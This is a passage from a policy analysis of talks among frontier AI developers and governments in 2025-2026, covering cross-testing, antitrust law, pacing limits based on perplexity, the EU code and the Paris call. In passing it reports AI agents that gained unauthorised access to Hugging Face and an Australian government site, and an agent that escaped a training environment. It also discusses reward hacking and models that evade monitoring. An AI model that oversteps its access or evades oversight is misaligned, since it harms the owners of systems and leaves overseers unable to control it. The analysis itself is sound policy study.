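The nuclear statement is similarly hard to attribute to private dialogue. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua have run a private dialogue on AI and security since 2019, and its participants discussed nuclear command. They may have helped Chinese officials become comfortable with the idea. But the American policy of 2022 had already given diplomats a text they could use, so they did not need one from the dialogue.

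Xiao's proposals of May 2026 match later official plans more closely. They included exchanges on evaluating AI safety and a channel for the governments to communicate about incidents. Washington and Beijing agreed to the channel in September, and Bessent put the exchange of testing methods on the agenda for November. However, a hotline is an obvious idea with a long Cold War history, and the formal proposal came from the Americans.

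Written evidence of the unofficial dialogues' influence is easier to find in China's own policy debate. In May 2026 an essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an influential foreign policy think tank, used the International AI Safety Report to argue that general-purpose AI was advancing quickly and that its risks had become a global issue. Governments commissioned that report, so the dialogues deserve at most part of the credit.

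Private talks may have more influence than these texts show, because an official who picks up an idea at a closed meeting has little reason to say where it came from. The scientists could make their influence easier to judge by publishing a precise definition of an AI incident now, with examples of what should and shouldn't trigger a call. If the two governments later adopted the same distinctions, coincidence would be a much less plausible explanation.

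## Talks among AI developers and the limits set by competition law

Frontier developers have had a standing forum since July 2023, when Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum to promote safety research, independent evaluations and best practices, according to Campus Technology's *Tech Companies Announce Frontier Model Forum to Address Safe, Responsible AI Development* (2023). Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The founding criteria, listed in Futurum Group's *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, and Anthropic Form AI Industry Group*, require members to develop and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to safety and contribute to joint projects. The Forum defines what counts as a frontier model, so existing members have a lot of influence over who can join.

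In March 2025 the members agreed to share information about weaknesses in models and their safeguards, attempts to misuse models, and new capabilities that could do serious harm. This was probably one of the easiest things for competitors to agree on, because a warning about a new way of getting past safeguards helps every member and the sender loses little by sharing it. The exchanges are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how often members warn each other or whether a warning has ever changed a release.

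The Forum can't fine a member or stop a launch, and it has no public procedure for settling disputes. Each developer still sets its own danger thresholds and decides when its models are safe enough to release. A few companies have discussed the harder questions separately.

### Rivals testing each other

In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's publicly available models, and both published the results on 27 August, as Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025) reports. According to Dataconomy, each company gave the other access to versions with reduced safeguards. The tests did not cover GPT-5, which OpenAI had not yet released.

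Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily), self-preservation and support for human misuse, among other things. Anthropic found two of the models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, worryingly willing to help with misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy. Each company made a modest concession by letting a competitor publish unflattering findings about it.

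The two companies managed this during a business dispute. A few weeks earlier, Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude, alleging that OpenAI had broken its terms of service, but it said it would keep access open for safety tests.

In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that the two companies had nearly agreed to stress-test each other's models. Their lawyers had worked on a legally binding text earlier in the year, according to SBS's *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진*. Each company would have accessed the other's models through an API, the connection that business customers use, and would have promised not to keep the other's data. 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试* adds that the deal excluded unreleased models.

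Press accounts differ on what happened to the deal. SBS cites a source who did not know whether the companies had concluded it before OpenAI's security incident in July. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) describes the negotiations as ongoing. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the deal reached the contracts stage and then fell through. Both companies declined to comment, and neither appears to have announced a signed contract since.

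The reason is also unclear. Amodei has worried that cooperation between leading developers could break competition law, but the two companies had already tested each other's models once without special permission. The plan may instead have begun to look too small, because the independent evaluators that both companies have since promised to admit could see far more than is visible through an API.

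Even a signed deal would not have covered the agent behind the July incident, because OpenAI had not released it. Musk suggested in September that rivals should test each other's models before release. That would cover unreleased models, but it would also reveal them to competitors.

### A standards body without a government

Within five weeks in the summer of 2026, Hassabis, Altman and Amodei each published a plan for regulating frontier AI. The Next Web's *AI's fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* explains that all three wanted independent testing of models before release and a single body to set standards and certify compliance. They disagreed about how much power the US government should have.

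OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the work had been going on for several weeks, so it began around August.

*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) summarises press reports that the planned authority would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. The authority is modelled on FINRA, but nobody has said what it could do to a company that ignored it.

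The White House order that would have provided federal oversight failed to win enough support inside the administration. According to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), Zuckerberg, who had publicly opposed the order, argues that developers already have strong natural incentives to move at a safe pace.

Without federal backing, the authority has no obvious way to bind Meta. Palazzolo and Efrati report in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Quietly Teaming Up in Washington* that, before an August deadline for a federal framework on frontier models, OpenAI and Anthropic were lobbying to make sure that Meta and SpaceXAI (Musk's company, also known as xAI) would have to comply too. The two companies may have wanted to stop careless rivals from gaining an advantage or to burden competitors who were already behind, and either motive would have led to the same lobbying.

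In September the companies hoped to launch the authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, and were still considering candidates for chief executive. None of the three appears to have announced a launch by early December. They signed the Dumfries House Principles in December, after two months of negotiation. LaCasse reports that the Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit, drafted the text, so the companies did not have to write it.

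### Whether these talks came before the crisis

Much of this activity, including the working group on the standards authority and Amodei's September essay, followed an OpenAI agent's intrusion into Hugging Face in July 2026. The 2025 tests, the Frontier Model Forum and at least the first talks on a testing contract came earlier. Amodei gave the intrusion as one reason for slowing down. He also warned that swarms of rogue agents could take over the internet in as little as six months, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

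The talks still count as pre-crisis because the breach did not cause major harm. But the companies were responding to a scare, so their speed in September is weak evidence of how they would have acted in a year without one.

The clearest changes in conduct that autumn were also unilateral. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped a training environment, and at the end of the month it cancelled a release over safety concerns. Amodei's plan consisted of permanent access for outside evaluators, common standards among developers, and coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments. A company can admit evaluators on its own, but it can't set common standards without talking to competitors, which raises a problem under competition law.

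### What competition law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US law from 1890, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Judges treat some agreements between competitors as illegal whatever the reason for them, especially those that fix prices, divide up customers or reduce output. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

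If AI developers agree to improve their models more slowly, customers get a worse model for the same subscription, just as they pay more for bread if bakers agree to bake fewer loaves. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for similarly agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and they settled without admitting guilt.

That slowdown harmed public health, while supporters of an AI slowdown expect it to make people safer, but this difference may not help them in court. A society of professional engineers had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was dangerous, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

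Developers have a better defence if their restriction is ancillary, meaning that it serves a legitimate joint project and is reasonably necessary for it. The planned testing contract is a good example:

- **A promise not to keep the other company's data.** This limits what each company can do, but neither would open its models to tests without it.
- **A promise to delay a release until the tests are finished.** This might be necessary, depending on how long the delay is and whether the tests could continue afterwards.
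- **A promise to improve all models more slowly.** The companies can test each other without this, so a judge would probably see it as a plain restriction of output.

Standard-setting is usually lawful, but members can abuse it. In 1980 makers of steel electrical conduit recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against approving plastic conduit. The proposal to approve it failed by four votes. The Supreme Court later upheld a finding that one of the steel companies had broken the Sherman Act. A standards authority run by three AI developers could face a similar claim if its rules happened to exclude freely downloadable models. Independent board members would reduce that risk if they could outvote the companies.

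In December 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department withdrew guidelines they had issued in 2000 on how they assessed joint projects between companies. Under the guidelines, the agencies would not normally challenge a project whose members together held 20% of the market or less. The largest AI developers may well exceed that share together, so they have mainly lost an explanation of how officials would judge their joint projects.

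### The waiver and the lawsuit

In his essay, Amodei asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (quoted in Business Standard, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, SpaceXAI face lawsuit over 'AI slowdown pact'*, 2026). Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation.

In *Buist v. Anthropic*, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay. They seek triple damages and an order against the alleged pact, on behalf of subscribers across the country. In *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, Stan (2026) reports that they treat the essay as the offer and the other executives' public replies as acceptance. The plaintiffs rely on no leaked emails or secret witnesses. They argue that asking for a waiver proves the companies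 knew they were coordinating, and that going ahead without one proves intent.

If courts accept that reasoning, companies that ask whether safety talks are legal will create evidence against themselves. That would discourage the open discussion a standing forum needs.

The plaintiffs still have to prove an agreement. Competitors may lawfully make similar decisions if each decides independently. Anthropic released a new model ten days after the essay, and the companies can argue that they never agreed on how much to slow down, for how long or by what measure. This is a good defence, but it also means that the September statements were not a negotiated agreement. If the companies did agree on terms precise enough for an outsider to detect a breach, the next lawsuit would be stronger.

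A government waiver might not solve the problem, because the FTC and the Justice Department can promise not to sue but can't stop customers from suing. Full protection has to come from a law. Congress has made narrow exceptions before. A 2015 law let competitors exchange warnings of cyberattacks without breaking competition law, while still forbidding them to fix prices. The Defense Production Act also gives companies a defence for voluntary agreements made for national defence under official supervision. Officials used it during the pandemic to let medical suppliers coordinate. The administration could try using the act for AI developers without a new law.

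The Trump administration so far seems not to favor antitrust exemptions for AI developers. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for new regulation, and called it possible "moat digging", Fladgate reports. Trump dismissed the idea of AI destroying humanity as a "HOAX", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. But the administration doesn't object to all coordination, since it brings six competing developers together to write standards under the White House accord.

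The plaintiffs noted in September that Congress had not enacted an exemption, and it does not appear to have enacted one since. In November Representative Lori Trahan published an updated FRONTIER Act. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as setting a federal minimum for AI rules and adding a category of catastrophic risk from AI that improves itself. Neither change would by itself let competitors agree to slow down.

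### Cartel or safety pact

The cartel objection is that four leading companies could all slow down, spend less on computing and keep charging the same price, and that strict standards could stop smaller companies from catching up. Chinese critics make a similar argument about countries. China Daily compared the proposed pact to a club that had drafted its membership rules before announcing the guest list.

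Supporters of coordination argue that no developer can safely slow down alone. OpenAI says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). In a repeated-game model, two developers who can't see each other's conduct may both cheat even though both would rather comply. Under the Sherman Act, solving this problem counts little in their favor, because much of the benefit goes to people who aren't their customers.

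The plaintiffs accept much of the safety argument. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says AI could "kill us all" if private companies control the safety rules. The disagreement is mostly about who gets to decide whether to limit competition. The plaintiffs say competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", but they don't object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or even for an exemption.

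A pact among developers would look less like a cartel if its limits applied to the leading companies first, if outsiders could read its terms, and if it expired unless officials renewed it, but it would still need legal protection.

### A limit measured by perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, a much more specific proposal than a slowdown. He also published OpenAI's own scores. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) covered the plan on 23 November. A week later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could rise as safety methods improved.

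Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads one token at a time, usually a word or part of a word, and gives each possible next token a probability. If the tokens that actually come next had probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × ... × pₙ)^(−1/n).

Suppose a text has three tokens and a model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, the cube root of that is 1/4, and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model's uncertainty was the same as if it had been choosing between four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave them 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4 would have a perplexity of about 2.5. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, which they call loss. The loss is 1.39 for the first model and 0.92 for the second.

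Altman and Brockman left out the terms that would be hardest to negotiate. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December by publishing the company's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan welcomes shared measures but argues that loss is a poor basis for a limit. Loss covers only pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, and leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards the model for good results on tasks such as writing code.

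IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's models. The capability score is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests.

| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule banning models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher. A rule banning models that score above 140 would have stopped o3 and allowed GPT-4.5. Three versions of Claude Sonnet also had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

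### Who gains from each measure

Unlike a limit on capability scores, a limit on loss favours developers that are good at reinforcement learning. A limit on computing favours the developers that train most efficiently. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, so a limit at that level would not have applied to them.

It is hard to say whether OpenAI chose the measure that suits it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's pretraining scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit just beyond GPT-4's score would have restricted OpenAI very little in that period, apart from ruling out GPT-4.5. But its scores have improved quickly since GPT-5.3, so a limit today could restrict it a lot. A limit just beyond its best unreleased model would not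 restrict it at first.

The two companies' curves also can't be compared directly, because perplexity depends on how a model divides text into tokens. Suppose two models each give a passage a probability of 1 in 4,096. A model that divides the passage into 12 tokens has a perplexity of 2, while one that divides it into six has a perplexity of 4, even though both predict the passage equally well. Developers could correct for this by measuring per character, but they would also need to use the same secret test text. A neutral laboratory could hold that text and run the measurements.

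Developers could also cheat by raising a model's perplexity without making it less capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a model could be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z. If a developer trained the better model in the three-token example to give one of its tokens a probability of one in a million, its perplexity would jump from 2.5 to about 159. The model would score far worse but could still write code. Larsen and colleagues nevertheless think a temporary limit on perplexity would be better than none, and would include one in a larger set of rules.

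OpenAI and Anthropic also disagree about safety. OpenAI wants the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor a model's behaviour. Kaplan concedes that models with stronger pretraining can do more reasoning without writing it down, so monitors can't read it. But he warns that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to chase rewards in unintended ways. Anthropic is also concerned that developers could use the waiting time to find better training methods, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026).

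Kaplan would combine several measures, including capability scores, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and outside auditors. He would also track how much AI speeds up research and have developers wait before using a new model to build the next one. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. These figures may reflect the danger better than perplexity does, but a company has more freedom in how it calculates them.

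The two sides could compromise by requiring extra safeguards for any model that crosses either a loss limit or a score limit. With the two limits above, that rule would have applied to o1, o3 and GPT-4.5. Neither company could then avoid the rule just by moving effort from one stage of training to the other.

Both companies have already made a concession by publishing data that helps their competitors, but neither has accepted a limit on pace. This fits the prediction that companies concede on disclosure before pace. As Kaplan describes OpenAI's plan, each developer would adopt the limits individually. That is safer under the Sherman Act than a joint promise, but it gives each company less assurance that the others will keep to the same limit.

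## Developers and governments negotiating together

A developer that wants its rivals to accept the same limits needs a government to enforce them, while a government that wants safer models needs information that only developers have. Developers and governments have bargained directly several times since 2024.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. This is a strong promise, but each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether it has crossed them.

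### Whether companies kept the Seoul promises

The deadline had a visible effect. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI all released frameworks in early February 2025, though xAI's was a draft. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before Seoul, so the promise required little more of them. By the end of 2025, 12 of the 20 companies had published a framework. Mistral, the leading French developer, and the three Chinese signatories had not published one.

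Researchers at SaferAI, a French non-profit, graded the 12 frameworks in a December 2025 study. They used 65 criteria based on how safety-critical industries identify, measure and reduce risks and decide who is responsible for them. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Nearly all the frameworks lacked a numerical limit on acceptable risk and a clear statement of which capabilities would make the company pause development.

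SaferAI graded companies' written plans, but a company can write a good plan and ignore it. A 2025 study led by Jennifer Wang came closer to testing conduct, though it covered an earlier set of promises, made to the White House in 2023. Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on protecting models from theft, but some of them may have good security that they haven't disclosed.

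The best-known dispute over the Seoul commitments concerned Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025. Google published its first safety report on the model about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its promise to be open about its testing. Google said it had kept its commitments. The dispute went no further because the Seoul signatories had not appointed anyone to interpret the text.

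Some companies have also loosened their own rules. OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025 so that it could relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without similar safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind. This partly fits the prediction that companies defect when a competitor gains ground, although both companies changed their rules before they were about to break them.

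### Outside testing in the EU's code

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which could harm society on a large scale. The act gives little detail on how, so the European Commission appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting of a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. About 1,000 participants commented, including developers, academics and campaign groups. Developers can sign the code and follow it to show that they are obeying the act. Those that don't sign must show this another way.

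The Commission published the drafts, which makes this the best-documented negotiation between developers and a public authority. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* found promising advances in the first drafts. Outside testing before release shows how the terms changed:

| Version | What developers would have to do |
|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Ensure enough independent expert testing, by the EU's AI Office or other outsiders |
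| Third draft, March 2025 | Get an outside assessment of systemic risks, unless the model counts as sufficiently safe |
| Final code, July 2025 | Have outsiders evaluate the model, with two exceptions |

Under the final code, a developer can skip outside evaluation if its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. It can also do so if it searched early for qualified evaluators, for example with a public call lasting 20 working days, and found none. In that case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

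Developers thus won two exceptions and a narrower task for outside testers, who test the model but need not review the company's whole case for releasing it. In return, developers accepted outside testing as the norm for new, more capable models. They also accepted deadlines for reporting serious incidents, from two days for a major disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms.

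The list of risks that every developer must assess also became shorter. The first draft included large-scale discrimination, but the final list includes only weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that developers had their own workshops with the chairs while most other participants had far less access. Their complaint doesn't prove that lobbying caused each change, since the chairs also had to stay within the AI Act. But it is a good reason to worry that companies will shape their own rules even when independent experts draft them.

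### Who signed, and what happens to those who didn't

By 1 August 2025, the day before the duties took effect, 26 organisations had signed the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta refused. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Meta may also have had a practical reason. It was giving its models away for download, and a developer can't easily monitor or recall a model that thousands of people have copied.

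xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and left out the chapters on transparency and copyright. It called the copyright rules overreach. Apparently it found rules about catastrophes easier to accept than rules about training data, which suggests that the safety chapter asked for less that it wasn't already willing to do. Because the code let companies choose their chapters, it was not a package deal. A single package might have made xAI accept the copyright rules, or it might have driven xAI away altogether.

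To encourage developers to sign the code, the Commission offered to concentrate on whether signatories followed it and, during the first year, to be lenient about gaps if a company was acting in good faith. On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to demand documents, evaluate models and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It does not appear to have fined anyone under these rules by early December. The EU postponed the AI Act's separate rules on high-risk uses by 16 months that summer, as Tanner and colleagues note, but developers of general-purpose models did not get the same delay.

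The code is close to a pre-crisis settlement. The parties disagreed openly and agreed on terms that a developer could break before any large harm occurred. It is harder to show that anyone changed their conduct, because developers send their full risk reports to the AI Office privately. The parties were also bargaining over how companies would obey an existing law, and governments without such a law have had to start from a weaker position.

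### Lunch at Évian

France invited AI executives to a working lunch with the leaders of the G7 at Évian on 17 June 2026. Altman told the leaders not to "cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine", according to Brookings. Hassabis wanted a US-led standards body, and Amodei asked governments to "resist the temptation to splinter". A single set of rules would save the companies money, so they had a commercial reason to ask for one.

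Governments wanted access to the models. The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026) reports that officials discussed making some countries or companies "trusted partners", which could use the most advanced models to strengthen their cyber defences. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said the technology's potential should be available to all countries.

These aims could have formed the basis of a deal, with common rules in return for access, but the leaders ended the summit without one. They adopted nine declarations, and the AI commitments that Tanner and colleagues describe mainly concern protecting children.

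### Access for those who follow the rules

Altman proposed a similar trade two weeks later. OpenAI had already backed a global body led by the United States with China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026). In the *Financial Times* on 1 July, Altman described a forum that would set standards, analyse risks and make AI "available to nations and companies that participate and follow the rules". SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reports that the forum was also meant to govern the labs and protect them from commercial pressure to race.

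The offer resembles the Montreal Protocol, which gave members money and technology and restricted trade with outsiders. It gives a country that trains no frontier models a reason to accept safety rules. But the reward may not last, because freely downloadable models are only about four months behind the best closed ones. A country that refused to join would get similar models about four months later, a delay that matters a great deal for cyber defence but much less for routine work such as translating tax forms.

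Members would also need to trust that the access would continue, because a government could forbid a company from exporting a model it had promised to supply. As SiliconANGLE points out, inspectors also can't look inside a training run as they can an aircraft. A developer could therefore break the rules without the other members noticing, and might keep its seat.

Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, argues in the Brookings commentary that the G7 should accept the industry's offer only if governments and civil society help write the standards and somebody enforces them. Otherwise, companies would get the uniform technical rules they already want, and governments would only appear to have done something.

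Wheeler's best precedent is the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to fight money laundering. It publishes lists of countries that fall short of its standards, and banks become wary of dealing with them. Something similar could work for AI if cloud providers and large customers avoided developers on such a list. However, the cloud providers would include Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which build or fund frontier models themselves.

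The AI for Good Global Commission already brings developers and governments together. Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, and Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, launched it on 2 July 2026 with the head of the UN's telecommunications agency. Its roughly 44 members include Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Jack Clark of Anthropic and the leaders of several countries. Tanner and colleagues report that at the first meeting, on 8 July, the members made it their priority to help the 2.2 billion people who are still offline. That is a worthwhile aim, but developers can support it without giving up anything dangerous.

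### The Paris call

On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 participants, some by video, to agree on the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Executives of seven companies took part, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026). Ten companies signed: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral, Hugging Face, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, 2026). Six countries also signed: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain.

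Google, Meta, China and the United States did not sign, although Scott Bessent took part in the meeting. At the UN in September, Trump had rejected international control of AI. Britain and Japan attended but are not on Stanciuc's list either. According to Libnanews (2026), Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states could monitor models in different ways.

The signatories committed themselves to a common framework for evaluating models, "building on existing frameworks", in the words of Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). ABC Color summarises what each side promised:

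- **Developers** will disclose what their models can do and their known risks, let qualified outsiders evaluate them, and build in ways to shut them down.
- **Governments** will clarify who is liable for large-scale damage and set up confidential channels for whistleblowers.
- **Both** will improve warnings of serious incidents and put non-sensitive test results in a public repository, in a standard format.

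Companies would disclose more and get clearer law in return. Six of the ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had already accepted outside evaluation by signing the EU's code. But they would disclose more through the repository, because the code lets them keep most of their results between themselves and the AI Office.

The French presidency's communiqué sets no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* describes the call as non-binding and quotes law professor Florian Martin-Bariteau, who agrees with its contents but says such promises have failed before. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, also thinks the call lacks effective enforcement. The signatories set no common limits on risk, so a company could publish alarming results in the agreed format and still release the model.

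The Paris call therefore isn't a pre-crisis settlement yet. The signatories could bring it closer to one by fixing a date for the first entries in the repository, because anyone could then see which companies were missing. Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 may provide an opportunity, since its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants AI to be a leading subject.

### The June export order

The United States got more from a developer in two weeks of June 2026, starting with an order, than any of these meetings did. On 2 June, Trump had signed the executive order inviting developers to give officials up to 30 days of access to new models. Tanner and colleagues point out that the order doesn't mention testing and leaves unclear whether this access will connect to the work of CAISI, the government's testing office. The order also put the Treasury and two security agencies in charge, so companies were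 volunteering access without knowing exactly how the government would use it.

Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, recount what followed:

1. Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, reportedly told Bessent about a jailbreak, a way round the safeguards, in Anthropic's Fable 5 model.
2. Officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and its sister model, Mythos 5. Amodei refused, arguing that the jailbreak was too narrow to justify it.
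3. The government imposed export controls that barred foreigners from using the models. Anthropic couldn't reliably identify foreign users, so it withdrew both models everywhere.
4. White House officials at first demanded a guarantee that nobody could get round the safeguards, which security experts said might be impossible.
5. On 26 June, after two weeks of talks, the government let about 100 vetted American organisations use Mythos 5. It lifted the controls completely on 30 June.

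Anthropic blocked the jailbreak and began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a shared scale for how serious jailbreaks are. It also improved its monitoring and agreed to work more closely with the authorities, according to Business Standard's *Time to evaluate AI's risks to institutions amid growing strategic concerns*. The government dropped its demand for perfect safeguards.

This episode passes more of the test than the Paris call does. The parties had a specific disagreement, and Anthropic changed what it did before any disaster had happened. Outsiders can also check whether the jailbreak still works, though not whether Anthropic is keeping its other commitments. But no standing forum was involved, and the two sides did not bargain as equals, because Anthropic was losing sales every day the models were offline and the government could wait.

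### Australia's planned duties

Australia has less power over American developers but also decided not to wait for an agreement. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government website with statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI revealed this only in late September, according to Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026).

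The Australian government ordered a quick review and accepted all 18 of its recommendations. On 10 November, the day after the Paris call, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced six duties for frontier developers, including independent evaluation and rapid reporting of serious incidents. *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers* (Mills, 2026) reports that a new regulator will be able to penalise companies that don't comply. The government expects to introduce the law in early 2027 and hasn't yet published a bill or the size of the penalties.

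A developer could leave a market as small as Australia's if the rules cost too much, but it is unlikely to leave over duties that resemble those it already has in Europe. Small countries can therefore gain some influence by copying each other's rules, even if they never persuade a developer to negotiate.

### When a threat produces concessions

Lau and colleagues write that OpenAI had not planned to restrict its GPT-5.6 models, but limited them to customers vetted by the White House when officials asked in late June. OpenAI had just seen Anthropic refuse a similar request and lose two products for two weeks under an order. That order probably made OpenAI more cooperative.

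A threat works less well when complying provides little protection. Suppose a new safeguard would cost Alder 3, and an order to withdraw its model would cost it 20. Alder expects a 40% chance of the order if it refuses to add the safeguard. If adding it cuts that chance to 10%, Alder saves 6 on average, which is more than the safeguard costs, so it should agree. If the government is unpredictable and the chance falls only to 30%, Alder saves just 2 on average and does better to refuse.

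American policy in June looked more like the unpredictable case. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told Anthropic that the department "reserves the right to reevaluate". Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI plan and was about to join OpenAI, said the government's requirements "change constantly" and are always secret. OpenAI had an interest in the matter, but Amodei, who wants governments to be able to block unsafe models, also asked for a transparent process based on technical facts.

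The order also made American promises less credible abroad. According to SecurityWeek, Macron welcomed the recognition that frontier models could be dangerous but called the response "strictly nationalist". The order came days before the Évian summit, where other governments were asking for dependable access to the same models. China's commerce ministry has discussed limiting exports of the country's best models, according to Business Standard's *AI export curbs blur the line between security and mercantilism*. If the United States and China can both cut off access overnight, Altman's forum has much less to offer its members.

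Published rules would keep the threat and remove some of the uncertainty. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft law that would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents and undergo two outside audits a year. Penalties would reach $1 million a day for each violation. In exchange, states could not regulate the development of AI models for three years, so developers would deal with one set of rules instead of several. Safety groups and trade unions object to this restriction on states. Still, the draft is one of the few proposals under which developers would know what they would get in return before they conceded anything.
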